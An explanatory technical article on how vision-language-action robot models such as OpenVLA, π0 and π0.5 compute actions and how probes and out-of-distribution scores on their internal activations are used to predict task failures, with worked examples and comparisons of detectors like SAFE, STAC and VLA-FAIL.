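# Using the internal activations of vision-language-action models to predict failures and unsafe actions

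## How vision-language-action models work and what can be read inside them

A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Given the instruction "put eggplant into pot" and a picture of the table, for example, the network computes where the arm should go next. Roboticists call any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does a *policy*. Most VLA models start out as vision-language models, which are networks that have learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. Engineers then train them further on recorded demonstrations of robots doing tasks, until their outputs match the demonstrated movements.

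VLA models fail often, and a failing robot can look much like a working one until it makes a visible mistake, such as dropping a cup. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups therefore built monitors that read the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while the robot works and raise an alarm when an attempt is failing or about to fail. Other groups edit the activations to change what the robot does. Both approaches depend on what the activations are and where in the network they occur.

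### One control step

OpenVLA, the simplest case, is a publicly released model with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training (*OpenVLA*, 2024). At each step it receives the instruction and one current camera image. It has no memory of the attempt so far, because the input includes nothing from earlier steps (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). Two image encoders turn the image into 256 patches, each represented by a list of numbers, and a small projector converts those lists into the format in which a language model receives words. The patches and the words of the instruction form one sequence. Each item in it, whether an image patch or a piece of a word, is called a *token*.

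The sequence then passes through the language model Llama 2, which has 32 layers according to *ROCKET* (2026). Each layer takes the vector at each token position, mixes in information from other positions through an operation called *attention*, and produces a new vector of 4,096 numbers, called an *activation*. At the image positions alone, OpenVLA computes 32 × 256 × 4,096 numbers, more than 33 million, for each movement of the arm. Nobody can look up what each number means. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. Each coordinate therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and a fact such as "the gripper is holding the bowl" is spread over several coordinates.

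OpenVLA outputs seven numbers that shift and turn the robot's hand and set its gripper. A language model can only produce words, so the designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with words for those bins. OpenVLA writes a movement as a string of these substitute words, about six times a second on a desktop graphics card. A later variant, described in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), produces continuous numbers instead of substitute words and computes several movements at once.

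The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a different approach in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which splits the work between a vision-language *backbone* of 3 billion parameters and a much smaller *action expert* of 300 million. The backbone processes two or three camera pictures and the instruction, while the action expert processes the robot's joint angles and upcoming movements. They run side by side through 18 layers and exchange information only through attention, in one direction. The movement tokens can draw on the pictures and the instruction, but the picture and instruction tokens have no access to the joint angles or the movements. The backbone's activations therefore reflect what the cameras and the instruction contain but not the movement being prepared, so a monitor has to read the action expert to get information about that movement.

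The action expert generates movements from noise using a method called *flow matching*. As Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) describe in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, training blends a demonstrated series of movements x₁ with random noise x₀ to get x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, where t is a random number between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀ from the blend. On the robot, the expert starts with pure noise and takes ten steps, each time predicting the direction towards a sensible series of movements and going a tenth of the way.

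The result is an *action chunk*, which in π0 is 50 future movements from one call of the network. Black and colleagues timed a call with three cameras at 73 milliseconds: 14 for encoding the images, 32 for the backbone, and 27 for the ten rounds in the action expert. The robot then executes the first 16 or 25 movements, depending on its control rate, without using new camera images. This takes 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and then the network is called again. A monitor that reads activations gets one new reading per call, so on π0 neither the monitor nor the policy can detect changes between calls.

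The successor model adds a step in plain English. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it, the model first turns the overall instruction ("put away the dishes") into a subtask ("pick up the plate") and then computes the action chunk from the pictures and the subtask alone. In symbols, with o for what the robot senses, ℓ for the instruction, ℓ̂ for the subtask and a for the chunk,

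π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

A supervisor can read the subtask without any special tool. The subtask shows which step the robot is attempting, but not whether the attempt is going well.

Monitors differ in which activations they read. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) reads the last layer, just before the network converts its activations into output. In OpenVLA that gives one vector per action word. In π0 it gives one vector for each movement in the chunk at each round of flow matching, or 500 vectors for 50 movements and ten rounds. The detector accepts only one vector, so *SAFE* tested the first, the last, those two joined, and the average, and chose whichever worked best on familiar tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reads the backbone of π0.5 instead. It averages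 the vectors for the room camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. Ahmed and colleagues read middle layers of both the backbone and the action expert, and process each token separately. Averaging is convenient, but Wulff and Cangelosi cite an analysis of five VLA models in which averaging over token positions destroyed information that the actions depended on.

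### Probes, rollouts and error rates

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes in an activation and returns a verdict, usually a single number. Suppose an activation had two coordinates instead of 4,096. A probe might compute

s = σ(2x₁ − x₂ − 1),

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For the activation (1.5, 0.5) the bracket comes to 1.5 and the score to 0.82. For (0.2, 0.9) the bracket comes to −1.5 and the score to 0.18. Training the probe means finding the three constants, here 2, −1 and −1, that give high scores to activations from failing attempts and low scores to activations from successful ones. The VLA model itself stays exactly as it was. Working detectors often replace the weighted sum with a network of one or two layers, but the principle is the same.

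If a probe separates successful runs from failed ones well, the activations contain information about failure, but the policy may not use that information when it moves the arm. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and checking whether the arm behaves differently.

The examples for training and testing come from *rollouts*. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from the start to success or the time limit, with a label for how it ended. During a rollout, the detector produces a *failure score* at every call of the network. The alarm goes off the first time the score crosses a threshold, so a rollout's highest score determines whether it sets off the alarm. Here are ten invented rollouts.

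| Rollout | Outcome | Highest failure score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | 0.92 |
| 2 | failed | 0.81 |
| 3 | succeeded | 0.71 |
| 4 | failed | 0.66 |
| 5 | succeeded | 0.52 |
| 6 | succeeded | 0.44 |
| 7 | failed | 0.38 |
| 8 | succeeded | 0.30 |
| 9 | succeeded | 0.21 |
| 10 | succeeded | 0.12 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the alarm goes off in three of the four failed rollouts, a *true-positive rate* of 75%. It also goes off in one of the six successful ones, a *false-positive rate* of 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all four failures but interrupts half of the successes. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms but misses half of the failures.

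The true-positive and false-positive rates depend on the threshold, so researchers usually summarize a detector across all thresholds with the *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second. It equals the probability that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table's 4 failures and 6 successes form 24 pairs of one failure and one success. Rollouts 1 and 2 outscore all six successes, rollout 4 outscores five and rollout 7 outscores three. The failure therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

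Neither the AUROC nor the true-positive rate depends on when the alarm went off. An alarm on the last frame of a failed rollout counts as a true positive, even if the robot has already spilled the soup. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also use an *early true-positive rate*, the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm comes no later than the *failure onset*. They define the onset as the moment the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that somebody needs to step in.

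### Where the tests take place, and how often the robots fail

Most of the experiments use the same few test beds. LIBERO is a simulator with household tasks on a tabletop, and its hardest suite, LIBERO-10, has ten long tasks. SimplerEnv recreates scenes from real robot datasets in simulation, with two different robots. Many groups run physical tests on a Franka arm, a common research robot. *SAFE* used a Franka for 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a knife on a plate, with 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of each.

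In LIBERO, the simulator stops a rollout when the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so failures always last longest. A detector that only counted seconds would get a perfect score. For its main comparison, SAFE scored every rollout of a task over the same number of steps, the length of the shortest one, and LIBERO results without a similar precaution are suspect. The benchmark is also becoming too easy for testing failure detectors. π0.5 succeeded so often that Ahmed and colleagues had to shift and rotate the objects to make 30% of attempts fail.

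Outside the benchmarks, VLA models fail often. *SAFE*, summarising earlier evaluations, put their success rate at 80–90% on *seen* tasks, those in the training data, and at 30–60% on unseen ones. Figures from 2026 suggest that the gap remains. *Zero-WAM* (2026) reports a test in RoboTwin, a robot simulator, with 43 training tasks and seven others for evaluation. The new model, which also learns from videos of people, succeeded in 46.95% of its attempts at the seven unseen tasks, against 17.45% and 10.98% for two comparison models. All three build on video models and ran in simulation, so their results aren't exactly comparable with *SAFE*'s 2025 range, but they don't suggest that anyone has solved the problem.

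Training a VLA model on a specific task helps but doesn't eliminate failures. *LM-X* (2026) reports an average success rate of 73.5% across seven tasks on four physical robots after task-specific training, compared with 50.7% for GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's VLA model. An unfamiliar object can lower the success rate, and the size of the drop depends on how much precision the task requires. *τ* (2026), which describes a VLA model with a sense of touch, reports that the success rate for plugging in a USB stick fell from 40% with the familiar stick to 30% with two new ones. For wiping a whiteboard, it fell only from 95% to 90%.

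If a robot fails in a quarter or half of its attempts, alarms are routine. Missed failures are a problem, but so are false alarms, because someone has to come and check each one.

### Failure, unsafe action, value violation

So far, "going wrong" has meant *task failure*, where the robot doesn't complete the task it was given. Two other problems are often confused with it. An *unsafe action* is a movement that can cause physical damage or injury, whether or not the task succeeds. A *value violation* is an act that people would judge the robot shouldn't do, however competently it does it.

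Suppose a robot is told to move a bottle of heart tablets from a kitchen counter to a shelf while a pan of hot oil is on the stove. If the gripper closes a centimetre short and the arm carries nothing to the shelf, the task fails but nobody is hurt. If the robot puts the bottle on the shelf but its elbow pushes the pan halfway over the edge of the stove on the way, the task succeeds but includes an unsafe action. If a visitor instead tells the robot to throw away the tablets, which their owner needs tonight, the robot can complete the task without any dangerous movement and still do something it shouldn't.

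A detector trained only to predict task failure will probably not raise an alarm in that last case. If the arm instead fumbled the bottle on the way to the bin and the tablets stayed on the counter, the detector would raise an alarm, even though this outcome is better.

In the SAFE experiments, a rollout is labeled a failure if the robot doesn't accomplish the task and a success otherwise. If the Franka arm puts the knife on the plate, the rollout is a success however close the blade came to somebody's hand. Task failure and physical danger do overlap. Podolinsky and colleagues motivate their work with failures that damage equipment or endanger people, and a dropped pan is both a failure and a hazard. But because the two overlap only in some cases, good results at detecting task failure are weak evidence that a detector would also catch physical danger.

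### Why read activations at all

One can also monitor a robot without reading the policy's activations. A large vision-language model can assess from video whether the task is going well, but each assessment requires running another big network while the robot waits or carries on unsupervised. Another method samples several action chunks from the policy at the same moment and treats disagreement among them as a sign of trouble, but this also takes time. On the graphics card used for *SAFE*, computing ten chunks instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST, a version that writes its actions as tokens, 2.21 times slower. Comparing each chunk with the previous one where they overlap takes less computation, but OpenVLA produces one movement at a time, so it has no overlap to compare.

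A probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the policy already computes. The SAFE detector runs in less than a millisecond, under 1% of the time π0 takes per call. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe for π0.5 is just as fast and has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size.

Speed and cost alone would justify using probes, but a more ambitious aim is early warning. The policy computes a whole chunk of actions before the arm starts to carry it out, so in principle a probe can score the next half second of behaviour before it happens. The activations may also hold distinctions that no camera can record. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a gripper closes short of a bowl. An onlooker can't tell whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or decided to close too soon, but the activations can differ between the two cases. If the internal signal for "close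 the gripper next" is on while the signal for "gripper near the bowl" is still off, the policy decided too early, and a probe can detect the mismatch before the fingers meet.

The evidence for early warning is mixed. The SAFE results suggest that a probe can sometimes raise the alarm before a human annotator would mark the failure. In π0.5 simulations, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor caught 99% of failures, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 steps for a monitor on the unprocessed activations.

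## Training a failure detector on recorded successes and failures

How early a probe warns, and on which tasks, depends on the recordings it learns from. Most failure detectors before 2025 learned from recordings of a single task and worked only on that task, according to *SAFE*. That is enough for a robot with one job, but a VLA model accepts any written instruction, and nobody can record dozens of failures for every possible task. *SAFE* therefore trained one detector on several tasks together and tested it on tasks left out of training. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their own probe the same way and used SAFE as a baseline.

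### What goes into the training set

Researchers first run the policy on a set of tasks. At each call of the network, they save the activation, along with the camera images, the instruction and the action chunk. When the rollout ends, they label the whole rollout y = 1 if the robot failed or y = 0 if it succeeded. Nobody has to watch the video and mark when the robot went wrong, and in LIBERO the simulator detects success.

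Labeling a whole rollout as a success or failure takes little effort, but it is imprecise because training treats every step of a failed rollout as an example of failure. If a robot carries a pot normally for twenty model calls and drops it on the twenty-first, the activations from the first twenty calls are also labeled as failures. Park, Li and colleagues argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) that copying one label to every step obscures failure signals confined to part of the rollout.

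The wrong labels partly cancel out. Normal carrying also appears in successful rollouts with the opposite label, and a network cannot give the same activation both a high and a low score. Activations recorded after the gripper has lost its pot occur mostly in failed rollouts, so their labels are more consistent. The detector therefore learns mainly to recognise a mistake that has already happened. Podolinsky and colleagues want to predict failures before they happen, so from each failed rollout they train only on the part before the failure onset.

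### Which activations to keep

π0 produces hundreds of last-layer vectors per call, but SAFE accepts only one, so the researchers pooled separately over the movements in the chunk and over the rounds of flow matching. For instance, taking the first movement and the last round keeps the nearly finished version of the arm's next movement. With π0-FAST, they also tried taking the activation either before or after the final normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size.

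The researchers chose among these options by grid search, training a detector for every combination of settings and keeping the one with the highest AUROC on rollouts held back from the seen tasks. For one version of the detector on π0, the search covered 135 combinations of pooling, learning rate and regularization (a penalty that keeps the detector's weights small). π0 succeeded in 85.2% of its LIBERO attempts, so the roughly 140 held-back rollouts in each split contained only about 20 failures. With that many combinations and that few failures, a detector can score highest by luck, so the AUROC on seen tasks is probably too high. They did not use the unseen tasks to choose settings. On the physical Franka arm, they averaged over the tokens instead of searching over pooling methods.

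The choice of layer doesn't seem to matter much. For *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park and colleagues trained their detector separately on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers and compared *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of successful rollouts that raise no alarm. Middle and late layers did slightly better, but the good layers were within about 3 percentage points of each other. Averaging the activations over all layers matched or beat the best single layer, with 85.2% on seen tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones. They tested only one policy on one benchmark, so another architecture could behave differently. Podolinsky and colleagues used activations from layer 18 of π0.5 and layer 16 of GR00T N1.7, but acknowledge that they didn't compare layers systematically.

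They also pool differently from SAFE, averaging the tokens from each of the two cameras and from the instruction separately. A single average over all tokens would nearly erase the instruction, because a camera image takes up hundreds of tokens and a short instruction perhaps a dozen. It would also blend the close view of the gripper with the view of the whole room. Using three averages instead of one makes the detector's input three times as long.

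*VLA-Scope* (2026) describes a detector for OpenVLA that, at each step, averages all activations since step 10. It compresses this mean to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the recordings vary most. The detector also uses 14 numbers that summarise the robot's movements so far, and seven indicators of how the scene differs from the training data, such as a moved camera or different lighting. A running mean smooths out noise but is slow to reflect a sudden slip, because after a hundred steps each new activation makes up only about 1% of the mean.

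These detectors run on different policies and tasks, and their published results don't settle which way of pooling is best.

### From activations to a score

The SAFE researchers tried two small networks. The first is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of stacked layers, with two layers and a hidden width of 256. It processes each call on its own. If e_t is the pooled activation at call t and g is the network, then σ(g(e_t)) is a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running sum of these numbers:

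s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

Suppose the robot loses its grip at the third of four successive calls, and the outputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Call t | Output | Score s_t | Distance from the maximum, t − s_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The score is a running sum of positive outputs, so it never falls, even when the robot recovers from a mistake. Small outputs also add up over a long rollout. Sixteen harmless outputs of 0.1 bring the score to 1.6, so a fixed threshold would eventually stop a robot that was succeeding slowly. SAFE instead compares the score with a threshold that changes over time, set by conformal prediction on recorded successes. In two successful rollouts on the physical arm, the score stopped rising once the task was complete, which means the outputs had dropped to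 nearly zero.

Training needs a *loss*, a number that is large when the scores are wrong and that the training procedure makes as small as it can. After t calls the score lies between 0 and t. For a failed rollout it should be close to t, and for a successful one close to 0, so the loss adds up the distances. This is an L1 loss, which means that it uses plain distances rather than, say, squared ones. Over all rollouts i,

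L = Σ_i [ y_i · Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) · Σ_t s_t ].

If the rollout in the table failed, its loss is 0.9 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.4 = 7.3. If it succeeded, the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.7.

Because each score is a running sum, the first output is part of all four scores and the last output is part of only one. Raising the first output by 0.1 lowers the loss of a failed rollout by 0.4, while the same change to the last output lowers it by 0.1. Training therefore gives the most weight to the earliest calls, when a robot that will fail has usually shown the least sign of it. This helps the network learn early signs of failure if they exist, but if they don't, it may instead learn which tasks and starting scenes tend to end badly, which is of little use on a new task.

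The second network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a set of numbers from one call to the next, 256 of them here, and updates them with each new activation. A final layer turns these into a score:

s_t = σ(LSTM(e₁, …, e_t)).

This score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again when the robot recovers. The training loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −Σ_i Σ_t [ y_i · log s_t + (1 − y_i) · log(1 − s_t) ].

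With natural logarithms, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 at a step of a failed rollout and 1.61 at a step of a successful one. A score of 0.99 at a step of a successful rollout gives a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

The two losses also treat ambiguous activations differently. Suppose the activations produced when a gripper moves towards a cup come from failed rollouts 30% of the time, and all of them are weighted equally. Cross-entropy is lowest if the network outputs 0.3 for them, the share of failures. The L1 loss is lowest at 0, the label for success, because the total absolute error is smallest when the output matches the majority label. An LSTM score is therefore closer to a probability of failure, while the MLP's running sum is closer to a count of the calls whose activations come more often from failures than from successes.

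Successes usually outnumber failures, so the researchers weight each group inversely to its frequency. For π0 on LIBERO, one failed rollout counts as much as nearly six successful ones. The networks are deliberately small to stop them memorising the training tasks. Training one takes less than a minute on a single graphics card.

### What the "failure zone" picture can show

A single detector can work across many tasks only if failures in different tasks leave similar traces in the activations. SAFE looked for such traces in the activations of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 using t-SNE, a method that maps vectors with thousands of coordinates to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. It then coloured the points from successful rollouts blue and those from failed rollouts on a scale from blue to red as the rollout progressed.

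The red points from different tasks gathered in one region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and its points moved into the zone after the drop. The points of a successful rollout stayed outside the zone throughout.

t-SNE works without the success and failure labels, so training can't have produced the grouping. Activations from failing robots in different tasks really did resemble each other. Beyond that the picture needs care, because no flat page can preserve all the distances among thousands of coordinates. The size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little, and groups that overlap on the page may be easy to separate in the full space. OpenVLA is an example. In most of its failures on LIBERO the robot freezes or shakes in place, and the points form small blobs all over the plot rather than one zone.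 *ReAP* (2026) likewise reports limited separation between successes and failures in a plot of OpenVLA's features. A trained SAFE detector nevertheless tells OpenVLA's failures from its successes well above chance, on unseen tasks too.

A cluster also doesn't show what its members have in common. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its movements typically become unstable and the arm moves into odd positions outside the camera's view. The zone may therefore reflect the arm being out of view more than failure in general. Timing could also contribute, because LIBERO stops successful rollouts early, so the latest steps come only from failures. The plot for the physical Franka arm, where the tasks were more varied, showed no clear separation. The researchers suggest that failures there had no common meaning.

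### Detectors that read the output instead

To test whether reading activations helps, SAFE compares its detector with methods that use only the policy's output. The simplest come from work on language models, where a low probability for the chosen words can indicate an invented answer. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each of the seven substitute words that make up a movement. If six of the words have probability 0.9 and the seventh has 0.2, the score based on the least likely word is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and the average of −log probability over all seven is 0.32. A variant uses *entropy*, which measures how widely the probability spreads over all the words the network could have chosen. These scores take little extra computation, but they can't be used with π0, which doesn't produce words.

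The researchers measured disagreement by sampling ten action chunks at the same moment and adding up the variance across the samples of every number in the chunk, or of only the numbers for position, rotation or gripper. With a closed gripper written as 1 and an open one as 0, the gripper's variance is 0.25 if five samples close it and five leave it open, and 0 if all ten agree. Another version, which allows for discrete alternatives, groups the samples by similar movement and computes the entropy of the grouping. Disagreement isn't always a bad sign, because a robot may have two equally good ways to pick up a cup.

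STAC, a method from earlier work on smaller policies, compares the movements that successive calls to the policy plan for the same moments. These plans overlap because each chunk extends past the point at which the policy computes the next one. For example, one call may plan a movement to the left at a moment when the next call plans a movement to the right. STAC draws many samples at both calls and measures the statistical distance between the two sets over the overlap. The original version used 256 samples, while SAFE used ten to reduce computation. SAFE also tested a single-sample version, STAC-Single. Neither STAC nor STAC-Single works with OpenVLA, because it plans one movement at a time.

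### How the detectors compare

The researchers recorded 50 rollouts of each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0. They randomly chose three tasks to hold out as unseen tasks. They used 60% of the rollouts on the other seven tasks for training and 40% for tuning the settings and testing on seen tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its attempts, π0-FAST in 60.2% and π0 in 85.2%.

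The SimplerEnv tests used two simulated robots with four tasks each and 100 rollouts per task. One task per robot was held out of detector training. The policy was an independent reproduction of π0, trained separately for each robot, so each robot needed its own detector. The physical test used π0-FAST on the 13 Franka tasks, including three unseen ones. The *SAFE* code repository also includes recordings of OpenVLA on a second physical arm, a WidowX.

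The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks, multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50. The nearest-neighbour method also uses activations but trains no network. It checks whether a new activation is closer to stored ones from failures or from successes. A dash means the researchers didn't or couldn't run the method.

| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 copy, SimplerEnv | Average in simulation | π0-FAST, Franka |
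|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely word | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| Gripper variance, ten samples | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 70.8 | – |
| STAC, ten samples | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 | – |
| STAC-Single | – | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 73.7 | 38.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 | 59.5 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 58.7 |
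| SAFE, MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 64.2 |

The two SAFE detectors have the highest averages in simulation, 78.0 and 77.0, against 73.9 for the best distance method. Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where the MLP is 13.5 points ahead of the nearest-neighbour method. Across the three LIBERO columns, the MLP's average lead is less than one point. SimplerEnv also has the least evidence, with one unseen task per robot and three random splits. The standard deviation over those splits was 8 points for the MLP and 12 for the nearest-neighbour method.

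The evidence for training a network on the activations, rather than storing them and measuring distances, is therefore weaker than the averages suggest. There is stronger evidence that activations contain information about failure, because both methods rely on them and beat chance in every column.

Output-based methods score highest in two of the LIBERO columns. STAC reaches 85.3 on π0-FAST against 84.5 for the LSTM, and gripper variance reaches 75.2 on π0 against 73.3 for the MLP. Both leads are small enough to count as ties, since the standard deviations are between 5 and 12 points. The larger difference is that output-based methods can do badly elsewhere. STAC falls to 47.9 on π0, slightly worse than guessing, and STAC-Single to 38.0 on the Franka.

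The way each policy fails probably explains much of this. A consistency check detects the unstable movements of a failing π0-FAST in LIBERO. But freezing was among the failures on the Franka, and a frozen robot looks consistent because it plans to stay still at every call. Word probabilities can also miss failures, because a policy can assign a high probability to a bad movement. On OpenVLA, all four versions of the word-probability score were between 50 and 54.

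Sampling also slows the policy, so the researchers ran the ten-sample methods only in simulation. Newer measurements suggest the delay is less serious on some systems. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated tests, STAC added 21 milliseconds per call to the 54 that GR00T N1.7 itself took. The robot then spent 400 milliseconds carrying out the chunk, so a delay of that size would fit within that time.

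In their data, accuracy is the stronger reason not to use STAC. They tested both detectors on unseen tasks in five simulated settings with π0.5 or GR00T N1.7, and counted only alarms raised by the time the failure began. SAFE's LSTM did better in four settings, and STAC did slightly better in the fifth, LIBERO-10 with π0.5.

SAFE's results are weakest on the physical robot. Its MLP scored 86.8 on the seen Franka tasks and 64.2 on the unseen ones, averaged over five random splits. It still came first, but a score of 64.2 means that it gave a random failed rollout a higher score than a random successful one less than two-thirds of the time. The detector therefore works far better for users who can record failures of the actual task.

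When SAFE raises an alarm, a person watching the robot can see why. In simulated tasks outside its training set, the LSTM raised an alarm when OpenVLA failed to grasp an object but still went through the motion of placing it. On the Franka, the MLP raised alarms after the policy froze or an object slipped out of the gripper. A camera can record all of these mistakes, so a detector might do as well using only the images.

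*ReAP* supports that idea with a detector that ignores the policy's activations and passes the camera images through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. With DINOv2's features simply averaged, the detector scored 0.635 on the paper's own accuracy measure, which isn't comparable with AUROC. The strongest rival method in the main comparison scored 0.622. Training an extra layer of features on recorded failures raised the detector's score to 0.671. The 0.013 lead over the rival without that training is small. Still, for visible mistakes, part of the appeal of the policy's activations may simply be that the policy already computes them, while an image-based detector has to run a second vision network.

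## Detecting failure without examples of failure

The Franka tests in *SAFE* took 390 failed attempts, 30 per task. Collecting that many failures is acceptable when the robot drops a marker, but not when it spills hot oil. The alternative, called *out-of-distribution detection*, is to model the activations from successful attempts and raise an alarm when new ones look different. It needs only successes, and anyone who has fine-tuned a VLA model already has some in the form of demonstrations. But this method measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation or fail in a familiar one.

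### Measuring how unusual an activation is

The obvious score is the distance between a new activation and the average of the familiar ones. Plain distance works badly, though, because some coordinates vary a lot in normal operation and others hardly at all. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is the new activation, μ is the mean of the familiar ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together.

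Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The formula then reduces to d² = x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean, but the first has d = √(4/4) = 1 and the second has d = √(4/0.25) = 4. The second distance is larger because a value of 2 is ordinary for the first coordinate but very rare for the second.

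The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. If both variances are 1 and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) lies at distance 1.0 and the point (1, −1) at distance 4.5. Neither coordinate of (1, −1) is unusual on its own, but the two normally rise and fall together.

One mean and one covariance matrix can only describe a single cloud of points. If the familiar activations form two clusters, around −5 and 5 on some coordinate, the mean is 0, and a new activation at 0 gets a distance of zero even though no familiar activation is near it. A robot that does many tasks may well produce many clusters. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem, but requires storing the familiar activations and searching through them.

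### VLA-FAIL: two scores and two thresholds

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's last layer with a check on the movements the policy plans. The paper tests this combination on π0.5 and on X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters.

Flow matching complicates the distance score because the action expert starts from random noise, so the same scene produces different activations at every call. The method therefore reuses one noise sample for every reading and takes activations from the last layer in the first round of flow matching. It doesn't use later rounds because the expert's input then depends on the movement being generated, so a fixed input would itself be unusual for some scenes. The reading takes one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with the normal computation.

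Each movement in the chunk has its own vector of 1,024 numbers, and the researchers compute a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk. The score is the largest squared distance among them:

s = max_j (f_j − μ_j)ᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ (f_j − μ_j),

where f_j is the vector for movement j. (They add a tiny constant to the diagonal of each Σ_j so that the inverse exists.) A single mean and covariance for all positions did clearly worse on most tasks, perhaps because the network computes a movement far in the future differently from the next one. The means and covariances come from the fine-tuning demonstrations. For one task with π0.5, extracting the activations took an hour and the statistics another three minutes.

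The other score, *action chunk consistency*, compares successive plans rather than activations. In these experiments, π0.5 planned a chunk of 20 movements per call and usually executed ten, so the ten left over covered the same moments as the first ten of the next chunk. The score is the average difference between the gripper positions in the two plans, divided by how far the gripper is due to travel in that stretch. A difference of 1 cm counts as 0.5 when the planned movement spans 2 cm and as 0.05 when it spans 20 cm, so the score is more sensitive during slow, precise work.

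A policy that is working well also changes its plan sometimes, so the researchers smooth the score. Each new value is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the latest disagreement. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven calls to pass 0.5, a delay that the distance score doesn't have.

An alarm goes off when either score crosses its threshold. This catches more failures than one score alone, but it also adds false alarms. If each score alone interrupts 5% of successful runs, the two together can interrupt up to 10%.

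### How well it works

The physical tests covered six tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each for fine-tuning. In some rollouts, the researchers changed the set-up, for example by moving a toy kitchen or adding cubes of other colours, but the robot could always still do the task. They ran every rollout to the time limit, even after a success, so that a detector couldn't use elapsed time to identify failures.

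The reported metric is the area under the *precision-recall curve*. Recall is the true-positive rate, and precision is the share of alarms that come from rollouts that fail. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing scores the share of failures in the data, which differs between tasks. These are the results for π0.5, with averages calculated from the six tasks.

| Task | Guessing | Distance | Consistency | Either | STAC, 32 samples |
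|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Put one cup inside another | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Move a carrot from pan to pot | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Stack two T-shaped objects | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Put the named cup in a toy mixer | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
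| Average | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The π0.5 results offer weak support for Seligmann and colleagues' conclusion that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The consistency score alone beats the combination by 0.06 to 0.25 on three tasks and trails it by at most 0.06 on the other three. With X-VLA, both score about 0.94. Consistency alone also does well on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, where it averages 0.75 on π0.5 and the combination 0.72, with some 9,600 simulated rollouts per policy.

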